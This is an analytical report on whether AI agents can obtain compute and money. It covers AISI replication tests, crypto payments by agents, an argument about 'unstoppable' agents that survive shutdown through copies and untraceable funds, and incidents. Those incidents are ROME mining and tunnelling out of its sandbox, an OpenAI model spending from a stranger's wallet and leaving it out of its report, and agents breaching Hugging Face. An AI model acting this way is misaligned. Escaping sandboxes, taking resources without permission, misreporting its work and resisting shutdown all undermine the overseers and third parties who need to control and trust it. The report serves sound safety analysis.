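A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that wrote in its reasoning that it intended to underperform. In a few cases, though, a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. Such changes in behaviour are hard to rule out because agents can learn a lot about where they are. In April 2026, AISI described an agent in a sealed-off test environment that identified the institute by name and one of its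 human operators, despite countermeasures.

The tests probably underestimate agents at some steps and overestimate them at others. Installing a model on a test server is much like installing it on a rented one, so a low score there may mostly reflect a small budget or a poor scaffold, and real agents may do better. Simulated payment and identity checks, however, can easily be simpler than the ones real sellers use to keep out unwanted customers. A high score for obtaining compute is therefore good evidence that an agent can follow the steps of a purchase, but weaker evidence that a real provider would accept it as a customer.

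Testing agents on real providers would answer the question more directly, but it puts strangers at risk. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test more realistic. It paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and could resume most of its work, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Similar restrictions on replication tests would make it harder to find out how an agent fares with a seller who doesn't know about the experiment.

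## Paying with cryptocurrency: an OpenClaw agent and GPU networks that sell to software

In February 2026, an AI agent rented a server from a real hosting company and paid in bitcoin. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an existing AI model run commands, handle files and remember its user's earlier work, as Scientific American's *OpenClaw* explains. Agents in the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests had only attempted simplified versions of such purchases.

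The agent found a host that takes payment over Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments, and rented a virtual private server (a share of a computer in a data centre). It installed a second OpenClaw agent on the server and bought that agent access to an AI model from a reseller. Alby, a company that makes bitcoin wallets, promoted the case as the first in which an agent had "paid for its own infrastructure" over Lightning. According to *Cause for Concern* (2026), an article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted, the reseller confirmed that this was its first documented sale to an agent acting autonomously.

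The agent bought a small server and model access but no GPU time, so it had set up a new scaffold that still depended on a model running elsewhere. The host owned the hardware and could have deleted the server, and the reseller could have cancelled the model access, although MEXC's article claims that the second agent runs "on its own hardware" and operates independently of any human.

### What people had set up

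MEXC's article also says that no human approved the purchase or "even knew it was happening". The second claim is doubtful, because Roland Bewick, a core developer at Alby, had built a project for one agent to set up and fund another. The notes to a podcast interview with him, *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, call it his "autonomous agent onboarding project", and Alby calls it an experiment. Bewick may not have been watching when the payment went through, but he is unlikely to have been surprised that his agent rented a server.

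Alby's *Bitcoin Payments in OpenClaw, the Fast and Secure Way* describes how a person usually gives an agent money to spend. The person sets up a wallet, creates a connection to it and shares the connection with the agent, and can also set a monthly budget. If Bewick did something similar, the agent spent money that he or Alby had provided for this purpose. MEXC's article ends by saying that agents are spending "money nobody gave them permission to spend", which is almost certainly wrong.

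It is less clear how much of the plan was the agent's own. MEXC's article says that the agent "determined it needed dedicated infrastructure", but doesn't quote the agent's instructions. Bewick's project looks much more like an agent following a procedure its developer wrote for renting servers than one that thought of renting a server while doing something else. The article doesn't give the price either, though a small server typically costs a few dollars a month.

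Bewick has continued to use the setup. In the notes to another interview, the podcast host Jake describes an OpenClaw assistant that runs on a server Bewick pays for over Lightning and can start new agents to handle e-mail, code and research. This makes it more credible that the purchase worked as described. But Alby has a commercial interest in the story, since it markets its wallet with the line "Give your agent its own wallet" and tells customers that this will let the agent operate independently. According to MEXC's article, an AI wrote Alby's report on the case, which is another reason to rely on payment records rather than the report's description of what the agent decided.

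The article also describes a hypothetical in which a thousand such agents each start more agents, limited only by funds and available servers. Funds are a serious limit, because at roughly $200 a month each for model access, a thousand busy agents would need about $200,000 a month.

### How cryptocurrency changes the payment step

Unlike a payment card, a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't have to be in anyone's name. It needs only a private key, which is a very large secret number, and an address computed from that key. Any program can generate both in a fraction of a second. To send money, the program signs a message with the key, and the computers that run the network check that the signature is valid and the balance is sufficient. They have no information about who or what produced the signature.

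By contrast, regulators generally treat companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers as financial businesses. Alby ran such a service, which handled more than a million transactions a month. According to *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, Alby closed it in January 2025 rather than seek a licence that would have required identity checks, and told users to run their own wallets. Allen and colleagues explain in their survey of AI and cryptocurrency that US guidance from 2013 similarly treats those who exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not those who only use it.

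Cryptocurrency payments are also final. A cardholder can dispute a charge months later, and if the card was stolen, the seller usually loses both the money and whatever the thief used. Cloud providers therefore have a financial reason to find out who is paying. A seller that accepts bitcoin doesn't face this risk, so it has less need to know who its customers are. It may still want to know, because a customer who pays reliably can use a server to send spam or attack other computers.

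If an agent pays the wrong address or a fraudulent host in cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse the payment. An agent tricked by a false instruction can lose its whole balance in seconds.

With Lightning, two parties lock some bitcoin into a shared "channel" using a single transaction on bitcoin's public ledger. They can then pay each other any number of times by exchanging signed messages that update their balances, and can pay strangers through a chain of channels. The ledger records when a channel opens and closes, but not the payments in between.

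| | Payment card | Dollar stablecoin | Bitcoin over Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the payer needs | a card in the name of a person or company | a key and funds | a key and a funded channel |
| Can the payer reverse a payment? | often | no | no |
| Who can freeze the funds? | the card issuer | usually the company that issues the coin | nobody, though a channel partner can cause delay |
| What the public can see | nothing | every transfer | channels opening and closing |

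Bewick sees the lack of a link to a name as an advantage. He expects "really big problems" if everything an agent does is tied to its owner's identity, and wants agents to have their own wallets and accounts. This may give owners some privacy, but it also leaves a host with no obvious person to contact when it has a complaint about an agent.

### Payment standards for machines

A key lets an agent pay, but the agent also has to learn the price and prove to the seller that it has paid. According to Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, an agent that wants to try an online service usually has to get through a login page made for people, ask a person to add a payment method, create an access key and work out how to use the service. Papper attributes the difficulty to agents' lack of a stable identifier to sign up with and a built-in way to pay.

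New payment standards address the second problem by reviving an old web status code, 402 "Payment Required". The designers of the web's protocol reserved it for pages that cost money, just as the code 404 is for pages that can't be found. Allen and colleagues argue that 402 went almost unused because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can make such decisions quickly, within limits that its owner sets once.

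L402 is a version of this idea for Lightning. An agent requests something from a server, which replies with the code 402, a token and an invoice. The invoice contains a number *h*, which the seller's side computed from a secret number *r* with a one-way function:

*h* = SHA-256(*r*)

Computing *h* from *r* is easy, but finding *r* from *h* is practically impossible. The agent receives *r* only when its payment goes through, then repeats the request with the token and *r* attached. The server applies the function to *r*, and if the result equals *h*, the agent has paid. The agent never opens an account. In February 2026, Lightning Labs released a command-line tool that carries out these steps for an agent (*The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact*, 2026).

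A similar standard, x402, mostly uses stablecoins, which are tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. The server answers the agent's first request with the price, the token and network it accepts, and the address to pay. The agent signs an authorisation for the payment and sends it with a second request. The server, or a service acting for it, checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and returns what the agent asked for.

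Both standards suit very small purchases. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* points out that minimum card fees can make such payments uneconomic. If a card processor charged at least 30 cents, for example, a one-cent question to a model would cost 31 cents. Such fees matter to an agent that buys model access one question at a time, but hardly to one that rents eight GPUs for $40,000 a month. For the second agent, the main attraction of cryptocurrency is that it doesn't need a cardholder.

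The standards also allow sellers to require more than payment. A GPU company could accept x402 and still require an account, a quota request and a passport, so an agent can skip the login only if the seller decides that payment is enough.

Much of the software that gives agents wallets is designed to keep the agents under someone's control. Lightning Labs' tools can keep the private key on a separate machine that the agent can't read. The Amazon design that HKU SPACE AI Hub describes is meant to limit the damage if someone manipulates the model. It restricts whom the agent can pay, how much it can pay at once and in total, and for how long. Allen and colleagues suggest similar caps, along with "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent whose spending suddenly speeds up. In such a setup, the agent can only request payments from the wallet, and the owner can withdraw that ability.

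An agent could avoid these limits by generating its own key for a new wallet, but that wallet would start empty. To fund it, the agent would have to transfer money from a wallet that has limits, receive a gift, earn money or steal it.

### GPU networks that advertise to agents

An agent can pay for GPUs only if a seller will do business with software, and on 25 March 2026 the compute marketplace io.net announced that it would. In a press release published in The Green Sheet as *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), io.net promised that agents could obtain GPUs "without human intervention" and without an enterprise contract. Its *Compute for agents, by agents* (2026), published the same day, listed logins, KYC verification and approval workflows among the "human barriers" in existing AI infrastructure. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026)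 went further and stated that agents could rent GPUs and pay in stablecoins without a KYC form or a login.

io.net's *Agent Cloud* technical documentation describes the service more modestly, as a connector that uses the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to give AI models access to outside tools). It lets a coding agent such as Claude Code send instructions to io.net, so the user doesn't have to click through a dashboard. In the documentation's example, a user tells an agent to find the cheapest cluster of four H100s and "deploy my PyTorch image", which means to start the user's own software on it.

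The connector accepts an API key, which identifies the io.net account making a request. Someone must first open that account, put money into it and give the agent the key. BlockEden.xyz's "no login" is therefore true only in that the agent doesn't fill in a login form each time. At the index price for October 2026, renting the four H100s in the example for 30 days would cost $7,891.

The account holder also keeps some control. API Evangelist, a directory of APIs, lists an io.net service for creating API keys with their own credit limits, tracking spending on each key and revoking keys. The keys can also be restricted to particular models, which suggests that io.net designed them mainly for model access rather than GPU rental.

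Hyperbolic, another GPU marketplace, was among the companies that had sold the same idea before. About a year earlier, it released a toolkit that let agents check which GPUs were available, rent them and log in to them. The toolkit also required an API key, which a developer got by creating a Hyperbolic account. An agent might be able to create the account itself, but it would have to complete an ordinary sign-up form, and neither product helps with that.

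There seems to be no independent account of an agent using either service to rent GPUs with money it controlled and an account it had opened. It is easier for an agent to start a machine on an account that a person supplies, and this is surely common by now. ARC Evals asked GPT-4 to do essentially this on Amazon's cloud in 2023, and people now routinely let coding agents manage servers. These products make that kind of rental more convenient, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could rent compute without a person supplying the money or account.

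### The argument for unstoppable agents

Allen and colleagues, whose survey comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group that spans several universities and companies, worry about agents with no owner in control. They define an "unstoppable autonomous agent" as one that nobody can shut down, and which may also have a cryptocurrency wallet, social media accounts and other tools. Their case spreads over several parts of the survey. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

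1. Someone deliberately releases an agent built to persist, or an agent made for ordinary work escapes its restrictions and copies itself.
2. Agents are becoming able to do this. The length of the tasks they can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and some models can already make a working copy of themselves on the same machine.
3. An agent with its own key can hold and send money without registering, and nobody can reverse its payments.
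4. It can run on decentralised infrastructure, where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene.
5. It will tend to resist being stopped, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal.
6. The law looks for an operator to hold responsible, and there may be no human directing the agent.

The first premise is easy to accept, at least for deliberate releases, since people have already released agents with instructions to keep themselves running. The second is getting stronger, and the survey's evidence that agents still fell short comes from the first RepliBench results, published in early 2025. The fifth premise describes a tendency, and how strongly it applies to today's models is disputed. But an agent doesn't need to develop a motive to survive by itself if its owner has told it to survive.

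The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, about where the agent runs, and the survey gives a good reason to doubt it. In a later chapter on misconceptions, Allen and colleagues distinguish "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from "execution autonomy", resistance to tampering and shutdown. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy. A wallet provides neither. It lets an agent pay automatically, but whoever runs the servers can still switch them off.

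Blockchains do give execution autonomy to smart contracts, the small programs that run on them. Nobody can easily stop a smart contract because every computer that maintains the blockchain runs it, and the rest carry on if one drops out. A large language model would be far too expensive to run this way. At about $41,000 a month for each machine, a blockchain with a thousand computers all running Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $41 million a month to do the work of one machine. In practice, an agent can keep its money on a blockchain, but its model has to run on ordinary GPUs, whose owners can stop it.

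### Whether owners could stop one

Some hardware makes it harder for a machine's owner to notice an agent running on it. Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a chip that can hide programs and data, even from the machine's owner. API Evangelist lists a tool for checking that machines with this protection on io.net's network are genuine, including some with Nvidia's H200 GPUs. Businesses want the protection for confidential data, but it would also hide an agent. The owner could still turn the machine off but might not know there was a reason to.

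The agent could also prepare for shutdowns by running several copies. As an invented example, suppose that each copy has a 20% chance of being found and shut down in any month, independently of the others. A single copy has a 7% chance of lasting a year (0.8¹²). With five copies on unrelated hosts, the chance that at least one lasts a year is 30%. If the surviving copies bring the number back to five every month, the agent disappears only when all five are shut down in the same month. The chance of that in any given month is 0.032% (0.2⁵), so the agent has a 99.6% chance of lasting the year.

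This is the strongest argument for calling such an agent unstoppable. Each host can easily stop its own copy, but the agent survives because no host can stop the others. However, the calculation assumes that the copies share nothing that could fail. If they all pay from one wallet, and there is a 10% chance each month that someone freezes it, the chance of lasting a year drops from 99.6% to 28%. Running five copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro on separate machines would also cost over $204,000 a month. Five scaffolds on small servers would be far cheaper to host, but they would all depend on companies that sell model access.

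Targeting the agent's payments is therefore more promising than targeting any one machine. According to Allen and colleagues, machine payments in x402 and similar standards overwhelmingly use stablecoins, and the two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions. Because the ledger is public, an investigator who has identified one of the agent's payments can also see where the rest of its stablecoins went, and may find the other hosts that way.

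An agent's cryptocurrency can be hard to freeze or trace. To freeze it, someone must identify the right address and persuade the issuer to act, and sanctions lists weren't designed for software that has broken no sanctions. Bitcoin has no issuer, and some stablecoins are decentralised. Ledger addresses don't include their owners' names, and Lightning payments, which the agent in Alby's experiment used, aren't recorded individually on the ledger. But an agent that gives up ordinary stablecoins has fewer sellers to choose from, and if it holds bitcoin, its balance may lose a fifth of its value in the month before the rent is due.

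The supply of hardware also constrains agents, some much more than others. Allen and colleagues explain that machines on decentralised networks generally communicate over the public internet, which is much slower than the links inside a data centre. This severely hampers training a large model, which requires many GPUs to exchange data constantly. The largest model they knew of being trained on such a network had 72 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, about 39 times as many. Running a finished model is easier. If it fits on one machine with eight recent GPUs, slow connections to other machines hardly matter, and the agent needs only one host with the right equipment, though it may have to wait for one.

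An agent would also have little reason to insist on a decentralised network. In late 2025, Akash advertised average savings of 70% to 85% compared with AWS, and another network, Theta, advertised 50% to 70%. These comparisons overstate the networks' price advantage, because specialist GPU clouds that use no blockchain also undercut AWS, in one case by about 52% for an H100. If one of these companies accepted the agent's money, the agent could get better connections and perhaps a better choice of GPUs, but it would be renting from a company with a legal department.

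The legal premise is the hardest to answer. Financial rules apply mainly where people change cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and an agent that receives and spends only cryptocurrency may never do that. Courts and regulators have so far brought some blockchain services under the law by asking who put in the effort to run them. Allen and colleagues ask who that would be when an agent funds and operates a service itself. If a person released the agent, that person is the natural answer, as long as investigators can find them. Otherwise, the authorities would have to work through the agent's suppliers. Hosts have to pay for electricity, and most power companies don't take bitcoin, so the agent's money will usually pass through a business that has to identify its customers.

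## Three incidents with compute or money within reach: ROME, a test wallet and an AWS bill

The agent that rented a server with bitcoin in February 2026 had a wallet its developer meant it to use, and probably a plan he had written. Other agents have used compute or money in ways nobody asked for. One agent being trained by an Alibaba-affiliated team used its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Another, at OpenAI, paid fees from a stranger's test wallet. A third ran up a reported $6,531 bill in a day on its owner's AWS account.

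These incidents provide some evidence about inclination, which is what an agent tends to do when nobody has told it to. The replication tests mostly measured ability, which is what an agent can do if it tries, and the ARC Evals overseers even overrode the agents' refusals. An agent would need both inclination and ability to get compute against its owner's wishes.

### ROME and the mining on training servers

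*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an open-source agent model. ROME solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and 24.7% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Those scores were good for its size but far below the best of late 2025.

The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can run commands, and a grader scores the result. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The team's sandbox software restricted what each agent could reach over the network.

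Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network. Some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing repetitive calculations for a blockchain. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the traffic matched particular attempts in which the agent was running code. The logs showed the agent starting the relevant commands.

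The team confirmed that the agent had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs reserved for training. The agent had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to log in to a remote computer. Firewalls usually block incoming connections, but a reverse tunnel starts from the inside, and whoever is at the other end can then send commands back through it. No task had asked for or required mining or a tunnel.

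The mining raised the team's costs, but in its account of the incident the team does not report how much GPU time was lost, how many coins were mined, or who controlled the outside address or the wallet that would have received the coins. The team responded by building training tasks with hidden temptations, such as changing a protected system file as a shortcut, and training the model on examples of avoiding them.

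The incident takes up a few paragraphs of a long technical paper and became widely known only in March 2026. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites a Forbes article about it from 11 March. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* covered it under the subheading "AI wants to break free". The subheading goes beyond the evidence, because the team described what the agent did and quoted none of its reasoning.

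### By-product of training or resource-seeking

One explanation is that the reward system reinforced the mining by accident. A grader that checks only the final result rewards everything in a successful attempt, including commands that contributed nothing. ROME's training method assigns credit to whole chunks of interaction rather than single tokens, so a pointless command could be rewarded along with the useful ones around it. The model had also trained on a great deal of command-line work, so it would have been able to produce many different commands.

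The timing only partly supports this explanation. If training had steadily rewarded mining, the violations should have become more common, but the team found no clear pattern over time. The irregular violations look more like occasional stray behaviour that training neither strengthened nor removed.

The other explanation is that the agent was seeking resources. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent might learn to collect them without being rewarded specifically for that. Mining turns GPU time into money, and a tunnel gets past the firewall. An agent trying to operate outside its developer's control could use both. The unrequested behaviour also recurred over several runs.

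But there is no sign that the agent held the key to a wallet, spent any coins or used the tunnel to move itself elsewhere. It also had little to gain. In agentic training, the stage in which a model attempts its tasks may last only hundreds of seconds. Renting an H100 for ten minutes costs about 46 cents at October 2026 prices, and the coins would not have helped with a software task. To benefit later, the agent would have needed a way to find the money again in another attempt, and the team doesn't report one.

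The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects", which leaves it unclear whether they served some end, since "instrumental" suggests that they did and "side effects" suggests that they didn't.

Malware written by a person could also have been involved. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and criminals sometimes hide mining programs in software that others install. If the agent installed such a package, its command would have started the mining even though it hadn't chosen to mine. The team says its task prompts didn't ask for mining, but the files the agent worked on could still have contained something that triggered it. In that case, the incident would be evidence of carelessness about what the agent ran, not of a wish for resources.

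On the published evidence, the agent's mining on the team's GPUs is more likely to have been an accident of training than a search for resources. The agent's full logs could change that assessment, especially if they showed it creating a wallet or explaining why it wanted one.

### The OpenAI model and the test wallet

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code to run on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain where developers try out programs before using real money. According to *OpenAI Research Model Used Public Seed Phrase To Spend From Unauthorized Wallet* (Faridi, 2026), the model belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and its instructions let it add new smart contracts to the network if it couldn't find suitable existing ones. Adding a contract requires a fee in test tokens, but the instructions didn't provide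 an account that had any.

The model first tried to get free tokens from services for developers, as a person would, and failed. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, the model then checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases were public. A recovery phrase is a list of words that lets anyone who has it spend from the wallet. The model found an account with enough tokens, paid its fees from it and finished the task.

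OpenAI's logs show that the model considered whether it had permission to use the account and concluded that spending the tokens was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. But its final report left out the spending. OpenAI found out on 25 September, 91 days later, when it extended its monitoring to records of past activity.

The spending was arguably defensible, because somebody had made the phrase public, perhaps on purpose, and the tokens are supposed to be free. But the model didn't know whether the owner had meant to share the wallet, and another developer may have needed the tokens. If the model believed the spending was acceptable, it had no good reason to leave it out of the report. The omission might have been concealment, or the model might have considered the fee too small to mention. The press accounts don't quote any reasoning that would settle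 which it was.

OpenAI concluded in its own report, which Grigera Naón quotes, that a model may act on "its own judgment about likely harm" when it should have the account holder's permission. This is a fair description of the logged reasoning. It is less clear how far the behaviour would extend to real money, because half of the model's justification was that the tokens had no value. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents crossed more serious boundaries when they used exposed credentials to break into systems at Hugging Face.

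Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, treats the case as a failure of both authorisation and oversight. The authorisation problem began with the task, which required tokens but supplied none. The model could have stopped and reported that it had no funds, but a model rewarded for finishing tasks has a reason not to. The incident happened during a training task, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI Internal Model Uses Someone Else’s Funds on Sepolia Without Permission* (2026). If the grader checked only whether the contracts worked, the training may have rewarded the model for using the wallet. OpenAI has since added protections against internet access in similar tests and immediate alerts to its security staff when a model goes online without permission.

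### The agent that tried to scan a hobby network

On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 asked for help from the volunteers who run DN42, a hobby network where people practise the technology behind the internet's main connections. The account introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to join and index the network. It asked an administrator to register it, because its instructions didn't allow it to write code in repositories. It also said it had a deadline the following week, when the AWS key its user had given it would expire. Lan Tian (2026) published the exchange four days later in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

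The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission to write code. The owner agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance that draws on Lan Tian's account. The agent then proposed scanning a very large block of addresses every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second.

Scans are fairly common on DN42, and Lan Tian writes that many participants don't object to them. Someone planning one usually announces it on the mailing list, lets others opt out and keeps to a reasonable speed. The agent's plan was far from reasonable because its traffic could have overwhelmed participants' machines, which typically had connections of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second.

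The scan was also impossible. The block has about 2¹²⁰ addresses, which divide into 2⁵⁶ subnetworks of 2⁶⁴ addresses each. If each probe took 512 bits, scanning just one subnetwork would take

2⁶⁴ × 512 ÷ 10¹¹ ≈ 9.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 3,000 years. The agent planned to finish the whole block within the hour and then start again.

The agent rented five m8g.12xlarge instances from AWS for this, each with 48 virtual processors, along with other services to manage the traffic. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent then repeatedly reapplied the template for this set-up, which created duplicates. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the useful part of the job. The agent told the volunteers that its machines were "consuming credits with each passing hour", apparently to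 hurry them along rather than to give a reason for switching the machines off.

The volunteers may have caused some of the bill. Lan Tian describes a "silent consensus" among them to waste the agent's tokens and its owner's AWS money once they judged its intentions malicious. They gave it pointless calculations and procedures, and one volunteer sent it to a page of nonsense designed to trap language models. The agent noticed that the page was random words but never realised the volunteers were playing with it.

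### The owner's account and the size of the bill

The owner noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. The owner wrote to the volunteers, "i have stopped the agent, the cost too high", and promised to start a smaller one with a restricted AWS key and a speed limit of 100 megabits per second. The next day, someone claiming to be the owner asked the DN42 mailing list for cryptocurrency donations to cover the bill. The volunteers refused. AWS later cut the bill by 71%, to $1,894. The owner concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

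These figures are uncertain because they come from an anonymous person who was asking for money, and the blog post's author had not verified the bill. One DN42 participant had suspected a scam from the first message, and a Hacker News commenter wondered whether the whole incident was performance art.

Five machines alone also can't explain the amount. AWS's *EC2 RHEL Pricing* lists a 32-processor machine of the same family at 10.98 yuan an hour in one Chinese region, including a software licence. At the same price per processor, the five instances would have cost about 1,976 yuan for a day, or roughly $300. Prices in other regions differ, but not by a factor of twenty. Duplicate machines could make up some of the difference. One volunteer mentioned 30 servers, which would have cost about $1,700 or $1,800 a day. The rest could have come from the extra services and from egress, the traffic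 leaving the cloud, which AWS charges for by the gigabyte. Lan Tian's post has a section headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". So the bill is plausible, but it probably includes much more than the cost of the machines the agent chose.

### What a GPU quota would have changed

AWS classes the five instances as general-purpose machines. They run on ordinary processors, without GPUs, and are poorly suited to large AI models. The account's quota for such machines must have allowed at least 240 virtual processors (5 × 48), but AWS sets separate quotas for GPU machines, and this account's GPU quota may well have been zero. If so, an attempt to start a GPU machine would have failed with an error message and no charge.

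The agent would then have had to request a higher quota, and any delay would have given the owner more time to notice. But a language model can easily write such a request, and this one had already written a confident justification for five machines it didn't need. If AWS had approved the request, the quota would not have limited how long the machines ran.

The owner's reported bill would have covered about a day's rental of five AWS machines with eight H100s each, which costs $6,605 at the list price of $55.04 an hour per machine. Five machines with eight of the newer B300s each would cost $17,088 a day. An agent with the same access, on an account with a large enough GPU quota, could therefore have rented 40 data-centre GPUs before its owner saw a charge.

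Account owners can set a similar limit themselves. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends a rule that blocks expensive machine types on accounts that agents use. He also suggests an alert that arrives within minutes of a large machine starting. AWS's billing data can lag by 24 hours, so a spending alert would have reached this owner at about the same time as the charge.

### Permission, ability and inclination

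The three agents had different permissions. ROME was allowed to use its sandbox for its assigned tasks, but it diverted compute to something else. OpenAI's model was allowed to put contracts on a test network, but it took the funds from an account it had no right to use. The DN42 agent was authorized to spend its owner's money and did so with terrible judgement.

| | ROME | OpenAI's research model | DN42 agent |
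|---|---|---|---|
| What it had permission to do | complete training tasks in a sandbox | put contracts on a test network | use its owner's AWS account |
| What went wrong | it mined cryptocurrency and opened a tunnel | it paid fees from someone else's wallet | it rented far too much |
| How people noticed | firewall alerts | review of old records after 91 days | card charge after about a day |
| Known cost | no published figure | test tokens of little real value | $6,531, later $1,894 |

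The AWS incident is the best evidence that an agent can rent compute, because the DN42 agent started real servers there. Some of ARC Evals' 2023 agents had struggled to start even one AWS server. The DN42 agent set up a group of them, so it was clearly better at operating a cloud account. But its owner had supplied the account, the key and the card, and the agent couldn't work out that its job was impossible.

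OpenAI's model looked for funds and spent them without help, which the DN42 agent never had to do. The method would probably not pay for a GPU, because test tokens buy nothing outside the test network, and someone would probably soon empty a wallet that held real money and had a public recovery phrase. ROME's mining took even less of the skill needed to rent compute, because the GPUs were already running and there was no seller to deal with.

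The wallet incident is the best evidence of inclination. The model considered whether it had permission, then went ahead without asking anyone. But it seems to have been inclined to finish its task rather than to collect money. It looked for a wallet only after the permitted route had failed, and the published accounts mention no spending beyond the fees. An agent like this might take compute only if its task needed more than it had.

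ROME's mining would be more worrying if it was deliberate, because it served no task, but the evidence that it was deliberate is weak. The DN42 agent showed no sign of seeking computing power for itself. It picked an extravagant way to follow its instructions, said what it was doing and asked for approval to connect. A spending cap on its owner's account would have stopped it early, but such a cap would not have kept OpenAI's model out of a stranger's wallet.

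These incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI's public list of misaligned behaviour had 19 entries by mid-October 2026, but calculating a rate also requires the number of runs. ROME's team trained it on more than a million recorded attempts. If an agent takes resources without permission in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs would miss this about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), while a million runs would produce about a hundred cases.

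## The Hugging Face incident: exposed credentials and another customer's cloud container

In June 2026, one OpenAI model paid its fees from a stranger's test wallet. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, using software flaws and credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. They worked partly from a container that another customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. A container is a closed-off space in which a program runs on a shared machine. The agents used these cloud resources without permission, but for the break-in rather than to run a model.

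The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model gets a known software flaw and has to use it to break in. OpenAI kept them off the internet but let them install software packages from an internal store. Some agents found flaws in the store that let them reach the internet, and agents also used the store to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' records.

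Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that couldn't solve their task tried to fool the scoring program instead and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

The outside activity lasted from 8 to 13 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out on the 13th and announced a breach on the 16th. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged strange activity on the company's own systems. OpenAI linked this to the breach the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July.

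### A container on Modal and an account for storage

Modal runs its customers' code in containers. One customer was using Modal to host an application for CyberGym, a hacking test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports, citing Modal's chief technology officer, Bubna, that the customer had published an internet address through which anyone could run code in the customer's containers. OpenAI's agents first ran code there on the morning of 9 July and had full control of a container by that evening.

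The agents could reach the internet through the package store, but could send only limited kinds of request. From the container, they could run scripts, send any kind of request and get around blocks on direct access to Hugging Face. They used the container to test Hugging Face tokens and move files, including a private 731-megabyte file that they downloaded on 12 July. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Hugging Face called the container a "control, staging and egress base for the entire campaign". Hugging Face first described it only as an insecure sandbox on another company's infrastructure. On 29 July, according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face clarified that the agents had not compromised Modal itself.

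The agents used an account on another service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", to store stolen credentials, copied data and files for their attacks. They found a login for the account on 9 July in an archive of a public text-sharing site, uploaded their first files 45 minutes later, and kept using the account until 13 July. OpenAI doesn't describe them running any programs there.

An episode in May was closer to renting a machine, because agents launched new programs on strangers' accounts instead of taking over something a customer had already set up, as they did on Modal. On 26 May, OpenAI agents in an unrelated research run found six Hugging Face tokens that users had exposed. An agent used one of them to start a small web application on Spaces, Hugging Face's hosting service. The application answered a request four minutes later and then relayed a web search. Within 20 minutes of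 the first launch, agents had started a second application from another user's account. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode was connected with the July breach.

### Whether the agents logged in to Modal

OpenAI's two accounts of the outside resources don't quite match. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services during the incident. The update doesn't name the services, but the uses it describes fit the resources in the August report:

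| Use in the July update | Likely match in the August report | How the agents got in |
|---|---|---|
| relay and staging | the CyberGym application on Modal | no login required, then a flaw in the application |
| data storage | the account at Organization 1 | an exposed login |
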